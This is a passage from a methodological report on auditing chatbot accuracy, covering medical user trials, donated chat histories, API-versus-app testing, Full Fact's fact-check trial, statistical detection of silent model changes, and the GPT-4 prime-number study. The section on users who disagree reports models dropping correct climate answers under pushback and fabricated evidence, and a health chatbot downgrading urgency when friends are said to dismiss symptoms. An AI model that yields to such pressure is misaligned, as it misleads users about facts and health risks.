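Recruiting more people therefore helps more than having each person ask more questions. Doubling the questions per person to 26 would raise the effective number of independent answers from about 4,700 to 5,900, while doubling the people to 1,600 would raise it to about 9,500. Even if each of the 800 people asked a thousand questions, the effective number would stay below 8,000.

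The loss can be much larger when a few people supply most of the data. Sehgal and colleagues examined how often Prolific workers use ChatGPT to help them answer studies, and found such help in 1.00% of 712,930 submissions by 408 people. Treating the submissions as independent would give a margin of error of about 0.02 points. The researchers allowed for repeated submissions by the same people and got a range of 0.72% to 1.32%, which is roughly what 4,200 independent submissions would give. Just 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, so including or missing a few of them changes the result. (The low rate is also mildly reassuring for field tests, which rely on people doing the work themselves.)

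Answers to the same question are correlated too, because a question that is hard for one user is usually hard for others. This matters only if the auditor wants the 13 questions to represent a wider range of questions, in which case each one is a cluster of 800 answers. With a correlation of 0.1 within each question, the 10,400 answers give only as much information as about 130 independent answers, and the margin of error is over 5 points. A field test with many people and few questions can therefore compare users precisely but gives only a rough estimate of a chatbot's overall accuracy.

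### When a correct answer doesn't reach the user

Real users have to decide what to tell a chatbot, make sense of its reply and act on it. Copying a prepared question into the chatbot leaves out these steps. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, measured how much they matter.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, on a five-step scale from staying home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors read the scenarios and listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any method they would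 normally use at home. Each person imagined having the symptoms in one or two scenarios, then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those users' odds. The models alone identified the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

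The transcripts show where the correct answers got lost. The middle figure in the table is the average for the three models.

| Stage | Share with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model's answer to the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Mentioned at some point in the conversation | 69% |
| User's final answer | Under 34.5% |

Much of the first drop came from what users left out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user added more symptoms later. The second drop occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. At least half of those mentions were missing from the user's final answer. But users had no easy way to recognize the right condition, because the models suggested an average of 2.2 per conversation and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list.

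Some failures clearly came from the model. Two people used very similar words to describe the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

An audit of accuracy should count the advice to lie down as an error, because it was wrong given what the user had said. It should not count a correct warning that the user read and ignored. If it did, the error rate could rise because the users had changed, even though the chatbot was as accurate as before. The auditor should separately publish the share of people who end up with the right answer, since a health service deciding whether to recommend a chatbot needs that figure most.

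Replies to incomplete questions are harder to classify. If someone writes only "I have a bad headache", a chatbot that suggests rest has said nothing false, but a doctor would have asked whether the pain came on suddenly. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests based on ready-made cases skip the stage before the patient has put the problem into words. The auditor can list in the answer key the follow-up questions a good reply must include, and mark any that are missing as omissions.

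Participants in the trial read descriptions of symptoms. Someone with a real headache would know more about it and may take the advice more seriously. The three models tested are also old, and newer studies changed the design as well as the model, so none provides a directly comparable update to the 34.5% figure.

In the largest of these studies, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers had 13,917 Fitbit users describe their own symptoms to one of five chatbots built on Gemini, assigned at random. One let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before suggesting diagnoses. The interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate. An answer counted as correct if the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one a health professional had given the user. This fits the finding that users leave things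 out, and suggests that a company can recover some of the lost accuracy by making its chatbot ask more questions. But the researchers graded only the chatbot's list of diagnoses, so the study doesn't show whether users understood the list or acted on it. The user-guided version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is no longer a recent model.

Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants (9%) reported a diagnosis from a health professional, so the accuracy figures are limited to them. Breda and colleagues found that this group closely resembled the other participants in age, gender and weight. Its members may still have been sicker, or had illnesses that are easier to diagnose, since people rarely see a doctor about symptoms that disappear. To test whether Fitbit owners were unusual, the researchers also recruited 1,509 people from a general US panel. The chatbot's accuracy was 72.6% for the panel and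 77.7% for the Fitbit users, even though the two groups had quite different illnesses.

Users' own knowledge seems to matter as well. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model's help named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The students worked on different cases from the British public, so the trials are not directly comparable. But their training probably helps the students judge a model's suggestions better than most patients can, so a sample of well-informed volunteers would make a chatbot look more useful than it is to the public.

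Some recent studies measure outcomes other than error rates. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered three chatbots to 5,960 US adults preparing to see a doctor. Clinicians rated the conversations for safety and completeness, and participants reported how prepared they felt.

### When the user disagrees

Real users also argue, and a chatbot may abandon a correct answer when they do. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report on how well AI models answer questions about climate science. The best models got 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions right. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then by claiming expertise and finally with fabricated evidence. All 15 models abandoned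 at least some of their correct answers. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed.

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. This figure excludes correct answers that the models kept. If a third of the correct answers changed, about 27% of all correct answers changed at the first objection.

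The experiment shows what happens when a user disagrees, but the error rate also depends on how often users disagree. Suppose a chatbot's first answer is right 90% of the time, users dispute 5% of the right answers, and the chatbot abandons a third of the disputed answers. The share of conversations that end with a wrong answer rises from 10% to 11.5%. Users also dispute wrong answers, perhaps more often. If they dispute 20% of those and the chatbot corrects itself half the time, the share falls to 10.5%. Researchers who challenge only correct answers miss this benefit. A company could score well on their test by training its chatbot never to back down, but this would make the chatbot's mistakes harder to correct.

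The average also hides which users are affected. A person who disputes a correct answer about carbon dioxide probably already believed something false, and if the chatbot then changes its answer, they leave with its apparent support for that belief. An auditor can measure this by challenging both right and wrong answers and grading the first and last answer in each conversation.

Users can sway a chatbot without arguing with it. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested how urgently it tells people to seek care. According to the summary in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, the feature directed more than half of the emergencies to an appointment within 24 to 48 hours instead of an emergency department. In borderline cases, the odds of its advice shifting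 were about 12 times as high (plausible range 4 to 37) when the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, and most of the shifts were toward less urgent care. People do mention such things, and a test that uses only neat descriptions of symptoms will miss the effect.

### Donated chat histories

Instead of staging conversations, auditors can ask people to donate ones they have already had. Donors download their chat history from the company and pass it on, usually for a small payment. The auditor can then mark the chatbot's answers to questions that people wanted answered, with their original wording, follow-ups and objections. Marking is laborious because the answer key needs an entry for each answer, correct as of the day the chatbot gave it.

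Donors decide what to hand over, and many people decline. Sehgal and colleagues drew first on an earlier study of ChatGPT histories, in which 767 of 2,884 eligible people (27%) completed the study and donated. Months later, the researchers invited those 767 to share their Prolific records as well, and 425 did.

The researchers compared these 425 people with the 342 who did not share their records. The two groups used ChatGPT about equally, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day, and 1.18 messages a day in both. Differences in age, gender, ethnicity and country were small enough to be due to chance.

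This is reassuring about the second step only. All 767 had already agreed to donate their chats, so the comparison doesn't cover the 2,117 eligible people who hadn't. An auditor should worry about that group, because the most private subjects may be missing from donated chats, as in public chat collections. If chatbots make more mistakes on such subjects, donated histories will make them look more accurate than they are. Older people may also be underrepresented. Only 8% of donors with usable records were 55 or over, compared with 17% in the researchers' general survey of Prolific workers.

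A ChatGPT history also shows only part of a person's use of AI. More than three-quarters of the donors said they used another chatbot or AI service more than once a month. To measure the error rate across everything people ask AI services, an auditor would need histories from several companies.

People are more willing to donate chatbot conversations when they are asked for less. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, had 205 Swiss residents ask a chatbot about upcoming ballot initiatives, then asked whether they would donate the conversation, without their names, to train a public, open-source model. 91.7% agreed, compared with 27% of the ChatGPT users. But the ChatGPT users were asked for their whole history, while the Swiss participants were asked for one short conversation held for the study and knew that no company would profit. An auditor interested only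 in voting questions might therefore get more donors by asking for just those conversations.

Wildemann and Ambach gave some participants a panel of settings that let them limit how the researchers could use their data and for how long. The panel didn't raise the donation rate, which was already close to its maximum, but participants used it to set restrictions. People who are willing to donate their data evidently can still have firm views about how it is used. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, the second consent form said that the researchers might connect responses to "prior research records", without naming the ChatGPT histories. An ethics board approved this, but a donor could easily have missed what it meant. Auditors who plan to link records would do better to name them in the consent form.

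The auditor must also decide how to sample conversations from the histories. Picking the same number from each donor estimates the average user's error rate, like the 11% in the example above. Picking at random from the pooled conversations estimates the share of all answers that are wrong, but a few heavy users may dominate the sample.

### Company data and who can see it

Companies already hold their users' conversations, so they don't need donors. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the technical report released with the model in August 2025, gives error rates for prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI used an AI model with web access to check the answers. It found at least one major factual error in 4.8% of answers from the version that reasons before it replies, and in 11.6% from the faster version. Among earlier models, the rate was 22.0% for o3 and 20.6% for GPT-4o.

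OpenAI has since released newer models, but the figures still illustrate what a company can do that outsiders can't. The prompts reflect what ChatGPT's users ask, so OpenAI didn't have to guess weights from surveys or search data, or rely on volunteers. But outsiders can't see the prompts, the answers or the marks. The judge and human reviewers agreed on whether a claim was true only 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did. That may well be right, but readers can't check it.

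Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. Detailed rules for these requests took effect on October 29, 2025. Researchers apply through a national regulator. They must belong to a research organization, such as a university, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also be independent of commercial interests, which excludes companies that sell chatbot ratings.

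The obligation covers only services that the European Commission has designated, which need at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated Google Search and Bing in 2023, so researchers can try to obtain data about the AI features built into them. Access to data from a separate app such as ChatGPT depends on whether a designation covers the app, and whether it covers every conversation or only those that use web search. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. A designated company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. Article 40 also gives researchers easier access to a service's public material, but this is of little use for chatbots because most chats are private.

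EU data protection law entitles users to a copy of their own personal data, including what they have typed into a chatbot. An auditor who can't get conversations from the company can therefore ask users to share theirs.

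## Knowing which system and version was tested

An error rate describes the system that produced the answers, and a name like "Gemini" doesn't identify that system precisely enough. Two people who ask Gemini the same question on the same afternoon may get answers from different models because only one pays for a subscription, and the answers may draw on different web pages because the two people live in different countries. The system under test is everything that shapes an answer: the model, the company's instructions, web search, memory, the subscription, the user's location and the date, only some of which auditors can record.

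| Part of the system | What an auditor can record | What outsiders usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The name in the app or API, with any date in it | Whether the company has altered or compressed the model, or sends some questions to another one |
| Instructions | Any that the auditor adds or the company publishes | The full instructions in force that day |
| Web search | Whether it was on, and copies of the pages cited | Pages that the search found but the answer didn't cite |
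| Memory | Saved notes and settings, or the fact that the account was new | Which stored details the app used for an answer |
| Subscription | Free or paid, and any notices about usage limits | Whether the company uses a smaller model at busy times |
| Location | Where the connection came from, and the language settings | How the location affected the answer |
| Date | The time of every question | Whether the company was trying out different versions on different users |

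The hidden parts can change while the model's name stays the same. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) mention several cases from 2025 in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. On three occasions, rogue employees or a bad update altered the instructions given to Grok on X. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure also made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company noticed, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An auditor who tested Sonnet 4 at the peak would have measured a mixture of normal and affected answers. If the normal answers were wrong 10% of the time and the affected ones 30%, the audit would have found an error rate of 13.2%.

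### Full Fact's before-and-after trial

In February 2026, Full Fact began a trial in which its own work changed the system it was testing. Shortly before publishing a fact check, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim and put it to five models through APIs: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. They asked again after the article was online. They did not specify a model version for ChatGPT or Grok.

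Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months, many of them about pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro said that an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window was real, and Grok mistook a fire near Glasgow's main station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Some errors had little to do with the claim in the question. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no reports of Prince William challenging London's mayor over the city's priorities, but added, citing fake news articles, that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs.

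The list of 39 errors has 33 entries from before publication and 6 from after, and one entry can cover several models. Counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication and 7 after. Grok gave 23 of the 60, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10, ChatGPT 9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate from these counts.

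After publication, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right. Grok and one Gemini model corrected other answers by citing Full Fact's articles, including one about a fake image of Jewish charity ambulances on fire. But two Gemini models still said that a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but now denied that he was the mayor.

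Six of the seven later errors repeated earlier ones, so 54 of the 60 earlier wrong answers had disappeared if Full Fact asked every question again and listed every remaining error. But Full Fact says only that models corrected themselves "in some cases", so the real number may be lower.

Once a fact check is published, a chatbot with web search can find it and copy the verdict. The first round therefore tested how the models handle a claim that may not have been debunked yet, and the second tested whether they could find and use the fact check. Better results in the second round would not show that chatbots had become more accurate, since the same models could do just as badly on the next new rumor.

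The fact checks may not have caused every correction. Other news outlets could have covered the same claims in the meantime, and answers also vary at random. If a model answers certain questions wrong half the time, it will correctly answer about half of the ones it missed in the first round when asked again, even if nobody publishes anything. An auditor can estimate this random variation by asking each question several times before publication. Corrections that cite the fact check are better evidence that it caused the change.

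### Do API results describe the app?

Full Fact said outsiders can't tell which versions people are using in apps, so it sampled models through APIs. OpenAI replied that this did not test the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said Full Fact had used outdated models through "a developer channel that isn't representative of how most people use AI". X did not respond.

Companies have objected for years that the API differs from the app, that the difference affects accuracy, and that API results therefore don't describe what the public sees. When AI Democracy Projects tested models through APIs in 2024, Meta called the analysis "meaningless", saying that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would not use it to ask about elections.

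There is good evidence that APIs and apps differ. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* shows the same Claude model answering differently in the chatbot and through the API. Anthropic and Meta had also told Proof News that their chatbots' election safeguards did not carry over to their APIs. Google's complaint about outdated models is only partly fair. Two of the three Gemini models came from an older generation, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came from what Full Fact describes as Google's most recent generation. It still gave 7 wrong answers before publication.

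It is harder to know how these differences affect accuracy. A safeguard that sends voters to an official website could keep a chatbot from giving a wrong deadline, while one that stops it from endorsing candidates probably wouldn't. The app might have better search than the API, or its free version might use a weaker model. Without comparing the two, nobody knows whether the app makes more or fewer errors than the API.

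OpenAI also pointed out that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. A model that can't open a link can only guess what the picture shows, whereas someone using the app could upload it. This could explain many of the errors about pictures. They are still errors, because a chatbot that can't see a picture should say so instead of calling it real, but they may be much rarer among people who upload the file.

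API results describe the API correctly even if they don't describe the app accurately. AI Democracy Projects pointed out that developers build other products on these APIs, so voters may use the models without knowing it. An auditor can therefore publish the results as a test of the API, but needs evidence that the app gives similar answers before running a headline about what ChatGPT tells the public.

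Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic objected to the use of an API for part of the 2026 midterm voting study, because some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The study's organizers replied that they had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable.

Claude was wrong about a third of the time on voting questions in that study. If half of those answers came through the API and the web version was wrong only 10% of the time, the API would have to be wrong 57% of the time to produce the published rate. Comparing even fifty answers from each would almost certainly reveal a gap that large. But if nearly all the answers came through the API, the web version could be considerably more accurate, and readers would need the figures behind the word "comparable" to judge. Anthropic had also recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve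 replies to people asking for voting advice, so a comparison made before that change might not apply to the web version afterward.

### Testing the app and the API together

A paired test puts the same questions to the app and the API at about the same time, from the same place, with search on in both. People then mark the answers without knowing where each one came from. Suppose an auditor does this with 200 questions and gets these results:

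| | App right | App wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **API right** | 160 | 6 |
| **API wrong** | 14 | 20 |

The API is wrong on 34 questions (17%) and the app on 26 (13%), a difference of 4 percentage points. Only the 20 questions on which they disagree affect the difference. If *b* is the number that only the API got wrong, *c* the number that only the app got wrong and *n* the total, the margin of error is

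$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With *b* = 14, *c* = 6 and *n* = 200, the margin is 4.3 points. Two separate sets of 200 questions would have given a margin of about 7 points. The auditor can't be sure that the app is better, but can be fairly confident that its error rate is at most about 8 points lower. The company could reasonably say that the API result is somewhat too high, but not that it is meaningless.

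The auditor should ask each system every question at least twice to find out how many of the 20 disagreements are random. If the app's own answers differ on 18 questions, most of its disagreements with the API are probably random. The paired test with new accounts also provides little evidence about the answers that people with long chat histories get.

After Full Fact contacted Google, the company put the same claims to the Gemini website and said that "they were consistently debunked." This suggests that the website now answers questions about those claims accurately, but it doesn't show how the website would have answered before the fact checks came out. By the time of the retest, the website could search for the published articles, which had also helped some of the API models correct their answers.

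The choice of claims also favors the website. Retesting only the errors can only lower the error count, because it leaves out questions that the API answered correctly and the website might have got wrong. Google could also have changed the system after hearing about the errors, as it did with some answers after NPR's test of foreign propaganda. A fair comparison would put new claims to both the website and the API before anyone publishes a fact check.

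### Three ways to detect an unannounced change

An auditor who repeats a test months later needs to know whether the system has changed. Researchers have developed several statistical tests that check for changes in an endpoint, which is an API address where a company offers a particular model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole answers from two sources. The auditor picks about 25 prompts, such as the start of a Wikipedia paragraph for the model to continue, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from each source. If the model's maker has published it for download, one source can be a copy on the auditor's own computers. For a model like GPT-5, which OpenAI has not released for download, the auditor has to compare the API's current answers with answers saved from the same API before the change.

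A program then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same character. If the two sources are identical, an answer from one should resemble an answer from the other as closely as two answers from the same source resemble each other. The test measures

$$D = s_{AA} + s_{BB} - 2s_{AB}$$

where $s_{AA}$ and $s_{BB}$ are the average similarities between answers from the same source and $s_{AB}$ is the average similarity between answers from different sources. If answers from the same source match at 30% of positions and answers from different sources at 24%, *D* is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.48, or 0.12. The program then shuffles the answers between the sources many times and recalculates *D*. If shuffling rarely produces a difference that large, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

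In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven of them differed from the models that Meta had published. Some companies may have compressed the models to save money, or set them up incorrectly. Each test cost less than $1. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this.)

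The method misses some changes, especially small ones. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tried it on endpoints they had set up themselves. It missed a substituted model in 18.67% of tests and wrongly flagged a genuine one in 4.67%.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use much less text. Some APIs reveal the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens (words or pieces of words). The auditor sends just the letter "x", asks for a single token in reply and records the logarithms of these probabilities. They vary slightly from one request to the next, partly because of other traffic on the server, so the auditor repeats the request and averages the results. The difference between two periods is

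$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|a_i^{(1)} - a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $a_i^{(1)}$ and $a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in each period and *n* is the number of tokens compared. The auditor can again shuffle the results to find out whether chance explains the difference. In experiments on small models, this method could often detect a single additional step of training.

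The method works only if the API reveals probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that connects programs to models from many companies, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. They asked some of the other companies about the earlier changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

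In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues introduced a way to detect changes to a model without using token probabilities. It relies on inputs for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the model's answer. At a temperature of zero, a model is supposed to pick the most likely token every time, but when two are nearly tied, tiny variations in the calculation can change which one it picks. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

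To find such inputs, the auditor sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The auditor then collects 50 answers to each and rechecks each input at intervals with three requests. An unchanged model with two equally likely answers would give the same answer all three times 25% of the time, so one input is not enough. If the inputs behave independently, the chance of this happening on all five is about 0.1%.

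The researchers searched 131 endpoints and found at least one suitable input at up to 78% of them. They monitored only 53 endpoints, from an earlier set, once a day for 23 days and found eight changes. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

The table compares the methods. The costs are for hourly monitoring of one endpoint at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

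| Method | What it needs | Cost per year | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Many answers from the endpoint and from a reference | $146 | Small changes |
| Token probabilities | An API that reveals them | $0.14 | Changes that affect only later tokens |
| Nearly undecided inputs | A very low temperature and a visible first token | $2.20 | Changes that affect only later tokens, and any change at endpoints with no such inputs |

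None of the methods identifies the cause of a change, which could be a new model, a new instruction or a new type of computer chip. The two cheaper methods also rely on API settings that consumer apps normally don't offer. An auditor could apply Model Equality Testing to answers copied from an app, but changes in search results could make the answers differ even if the company had changed nothing.

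A detected change doesn't show whether the answers have become more or less accurate. If a company told its chatbot to use British spelling, the wording would change without affecting the facts. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between how much two endpoints' answers differed and how much their accuracy differed. The difference in wording accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap.

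Accuracy can also change a lot while the model appears to be the same. Zhang and colleagues bought access to Gemini 2.5 Flash from three resellers and checked each one by fingerprinting, which compares a model's replies to set questions with those of known models. All three matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was only about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. The reason is unknown. An auditor who reported a reseller's result as Google's would have published an error rate of about 63% instead of 16%.

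### A pinned version that seemed to change

Some APIs offer pinned versions, which the provider says will always serve the same model. Liu (2026) concluded in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* that OpenAI had silently updated one of these, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, between May and June 2026. If so, auditors could not rely on a pinned name to ensure that they were testing the same system each time.

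Liu used GPT-4o as a judge. Another model answered a series of tasks with different strategies, such as reasoning step by step, and GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a standard strategy. Strategies that won became more likely to come up again. Liu then measured how much earlier practice on text tasks affected the mix of strategies after practice on visual tasks:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert w_{\text{text, then visual}} - w_{\text{visual}} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{visual}} \rVert}$$

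Each *w* is a list of weights showing how often the model would use each strategy, and the double bars give the overall size of a list. If the earlier practice made no difference, γ is 0. γ ranged from 0.74 to 1.74 across eight runs in May, but was exactly 0 in all eight runs of the same procedure in June. Liu wrote that an unannounced model update was the only plausible explanation.

There are at least two others. Liu accessed the model through a reseller, api2d, rather than directly from OpenAI, and the reseller could have started sending requests to a different model. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in their audit of three resellers, where 11 of 24 endpoints failed the fingerprint check. In one case, a model sold as GPT-4o mini behaved more like Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model.

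A software fault is also plausible, because the June results were exactly zero. The program picked strategies at random, so even a judge with much weaker preferences would normally leave small differences between the final weights. But if the reseller returned error messages and the program skipped them, the weights would never move from their starting values, and γ would be exactly 0 in every run. Liu excluded another GPT-4o result from the paper as a "data artifact", and its accuracy and measure of preference were also both exactly zero. Other judges in the study produced many zeros too, so such results may have a more ordinary cause than an update.

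The effect came back on June 27, when Liu used the same pinned name through a different supplier, DMXAPI. Five runs with the original settings gave an average γ of 1.254. If DMXAPI really was passing requests to OpenAI, this suggests that OpenAI had not permanently replaced the model. OpenAI could have made a change and then reversed it, but a problem at the first reseller or in the software seems more likely. Liu calls the June 27 test a replication through the official API, but also says in the paper's limitations that no such replication was attempted.

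Liu also reports that chance would produce such a large difference between May and June less than once in 10,000 times. This is strong evidence that something changed, but it doesn't identify the cause. All eight June runs used the same reseller and probably much the same software, so a single fault could have affected every one of them. Sending the same requests directly to OpenAI on the same day would have helped identify the cause, whereas more runs in the same setup would not.

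The experiment measured which answers GPT-4o preferred as a judge, so even a confirmed update would not show that the model had become less accurate. An update would still matter to auditors who use a model to mark answers, because a change in the judge can be mistaken for a change in the chatbot being tested.

Chauvin and colleagues tracked the token probabilities of the same pinned version at OpenAI from June to December 2025 and found no change. Over the same months, they detected a change in a GPT-4o endpoint run by Microsoft's Azure. Their record ends before the period Liu studied, so it can't rule out an update in 2026, but a similar record for May and June 2026 would show whether OpenAI's own endpoint had changed.

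## Comparing accuracy from one version to the next

An error rate may differ between two rounds of an audit because the company changed the chatbot, the facts changed, the auditor asked different questions or marked more strictly, or different people were using the chatbot. The difference may also be due to chance. The BBC could not separate these causes in its two rounds of news questions because it changed both the questions and the chatbot subscriptions between rounds.

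### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose an auditor finds an error rate of 10% in March and 13% in September, after the company released a new version. If the company still offers the old version and the auditor has kept the March answers, the auditor can account for the difference in steps, changing only one thing at a time.

| Step | Error rate | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The March result | 10% | | |
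| September's markers mark the stored March answers again | 11% | +1 | Marking |
| The old version answers the March questions again in September, with an updated answer key | 13% | +2 | The world |
| The new version answers the same questions in September | 9% | −4 | The system |
| The new version answers September's questions | 12% | +3 | The questions |
| The auditor weights those answers by who uses the chatbot in September | 13% | +1 | The users |

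The error rate rose by 3 points even though the new version made fewer mistakes than the old one when both answered the same questions in the same month. An auditor with only the first and last figures would probably have reported that the chatbot had got worse.

The third row measures the effect of changes in the world only if the old version stayed the same, so the auditor also needs a way to detect unannounced changes to that version. Chance affects the results in every row, and the auditor can measure its effect by repeating a step with nothing changed.

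### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known comparison of versions dates from 2023, and companies have long since replaced the models in it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first draft, 500 of the questions asked whether a number such as 17,077 was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy on these fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Confino (2023), in Fortune's *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple…*, reported this as a fall from 98% to 2% on "a simple math problem".

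In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. They asked the same versions about 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

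A little algebra shows how a test with only one correct answer can make a changed habit look like a lost ability. Suppose a model can't tell primes from composites and simply answers "prime" with probability *h*. If a share *π* of the numbers in the test are prime, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi h + (1-\pi)(1-h)$$

When every number is prime, *π* is 1 and the accuracy equals *h*. If a model switches from saying "prime" 98% of the time to 2% of the time, its accuracy then falls from 98% to 2%, although it couldn't tell primes from composites before or after the switch. With only composites, the same switch would raise its accuracy from 2% to 98%. When half the numbers are prime, the accuracy is 50% for any *h*.

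Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the test in the final version of their paper. On this larger set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between model versions. If its answers about the primes were the same as in the draft, the totals break down as follows.

| Correct answers | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 488 of 500 | 12 of 500 |
| Composites | 352 of 500 | 499 of 500 |
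| All numbers | 840 (84.0%) | 511 (51.1%) |

The changed habit explains the near-total drop in accuracy on primes, but GPT-4 also became worse at telling primes from composites. When the March version called a number composite, it was right 97% of the time (352 of 364), compared with 51% for the June version, which is no better than chance.

This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who rated all the versions equally bad, probably because their composites were harder. They used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so a model couldn't spot a composite by its last digit. The March version could apparently recognize many easy composites but few of the hard ones.

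Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a model's capability from its behavior. A model may be able to do something but not do it in response to a particular prompt, and companies often adjust behavior after the expensive first stage of training. The prompt told GPT-4 to think step by step. In March it wrote 821 characters on average, but in June it did not follow the instruction and wrote about four, just enough for an answer like "No". A different prompt might have recovered the better answers. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed this sensitivity to prompts as one of three hard problems in testing language models.

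An accuracy audit should judge the answers a model gives, because a wrong answer misinforms the reader even if the model could have given the right one. Asking only about false rumors, as NewsGuard does in its yearly comparison, is a more serious problem, because a new version that simply doubted everything would appear much more accurate. Auditors could detect this by also asking about true stories that sound unlikely.

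The 2023 study also shows how much a marking rule can matter. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 programming problems and sent each complete reply to a website that runs and tests code. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which the website could not run. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the pass rate rose from 52% to 70%. The lower figure matters to a programmer whose software runs the replies automatically, and the higher one to someone who copies code out of a chat window. (The gain is only nine problems, so it could be partly luck.)

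### Questions whose answers should stay the same

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) followed 12 models through the campaign. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 wordings, some of which added a phrase such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". They sent the resulting 12,606 prompts to the models almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024, except for one group of questions that they asked weekly. Only four of the models could search the web.

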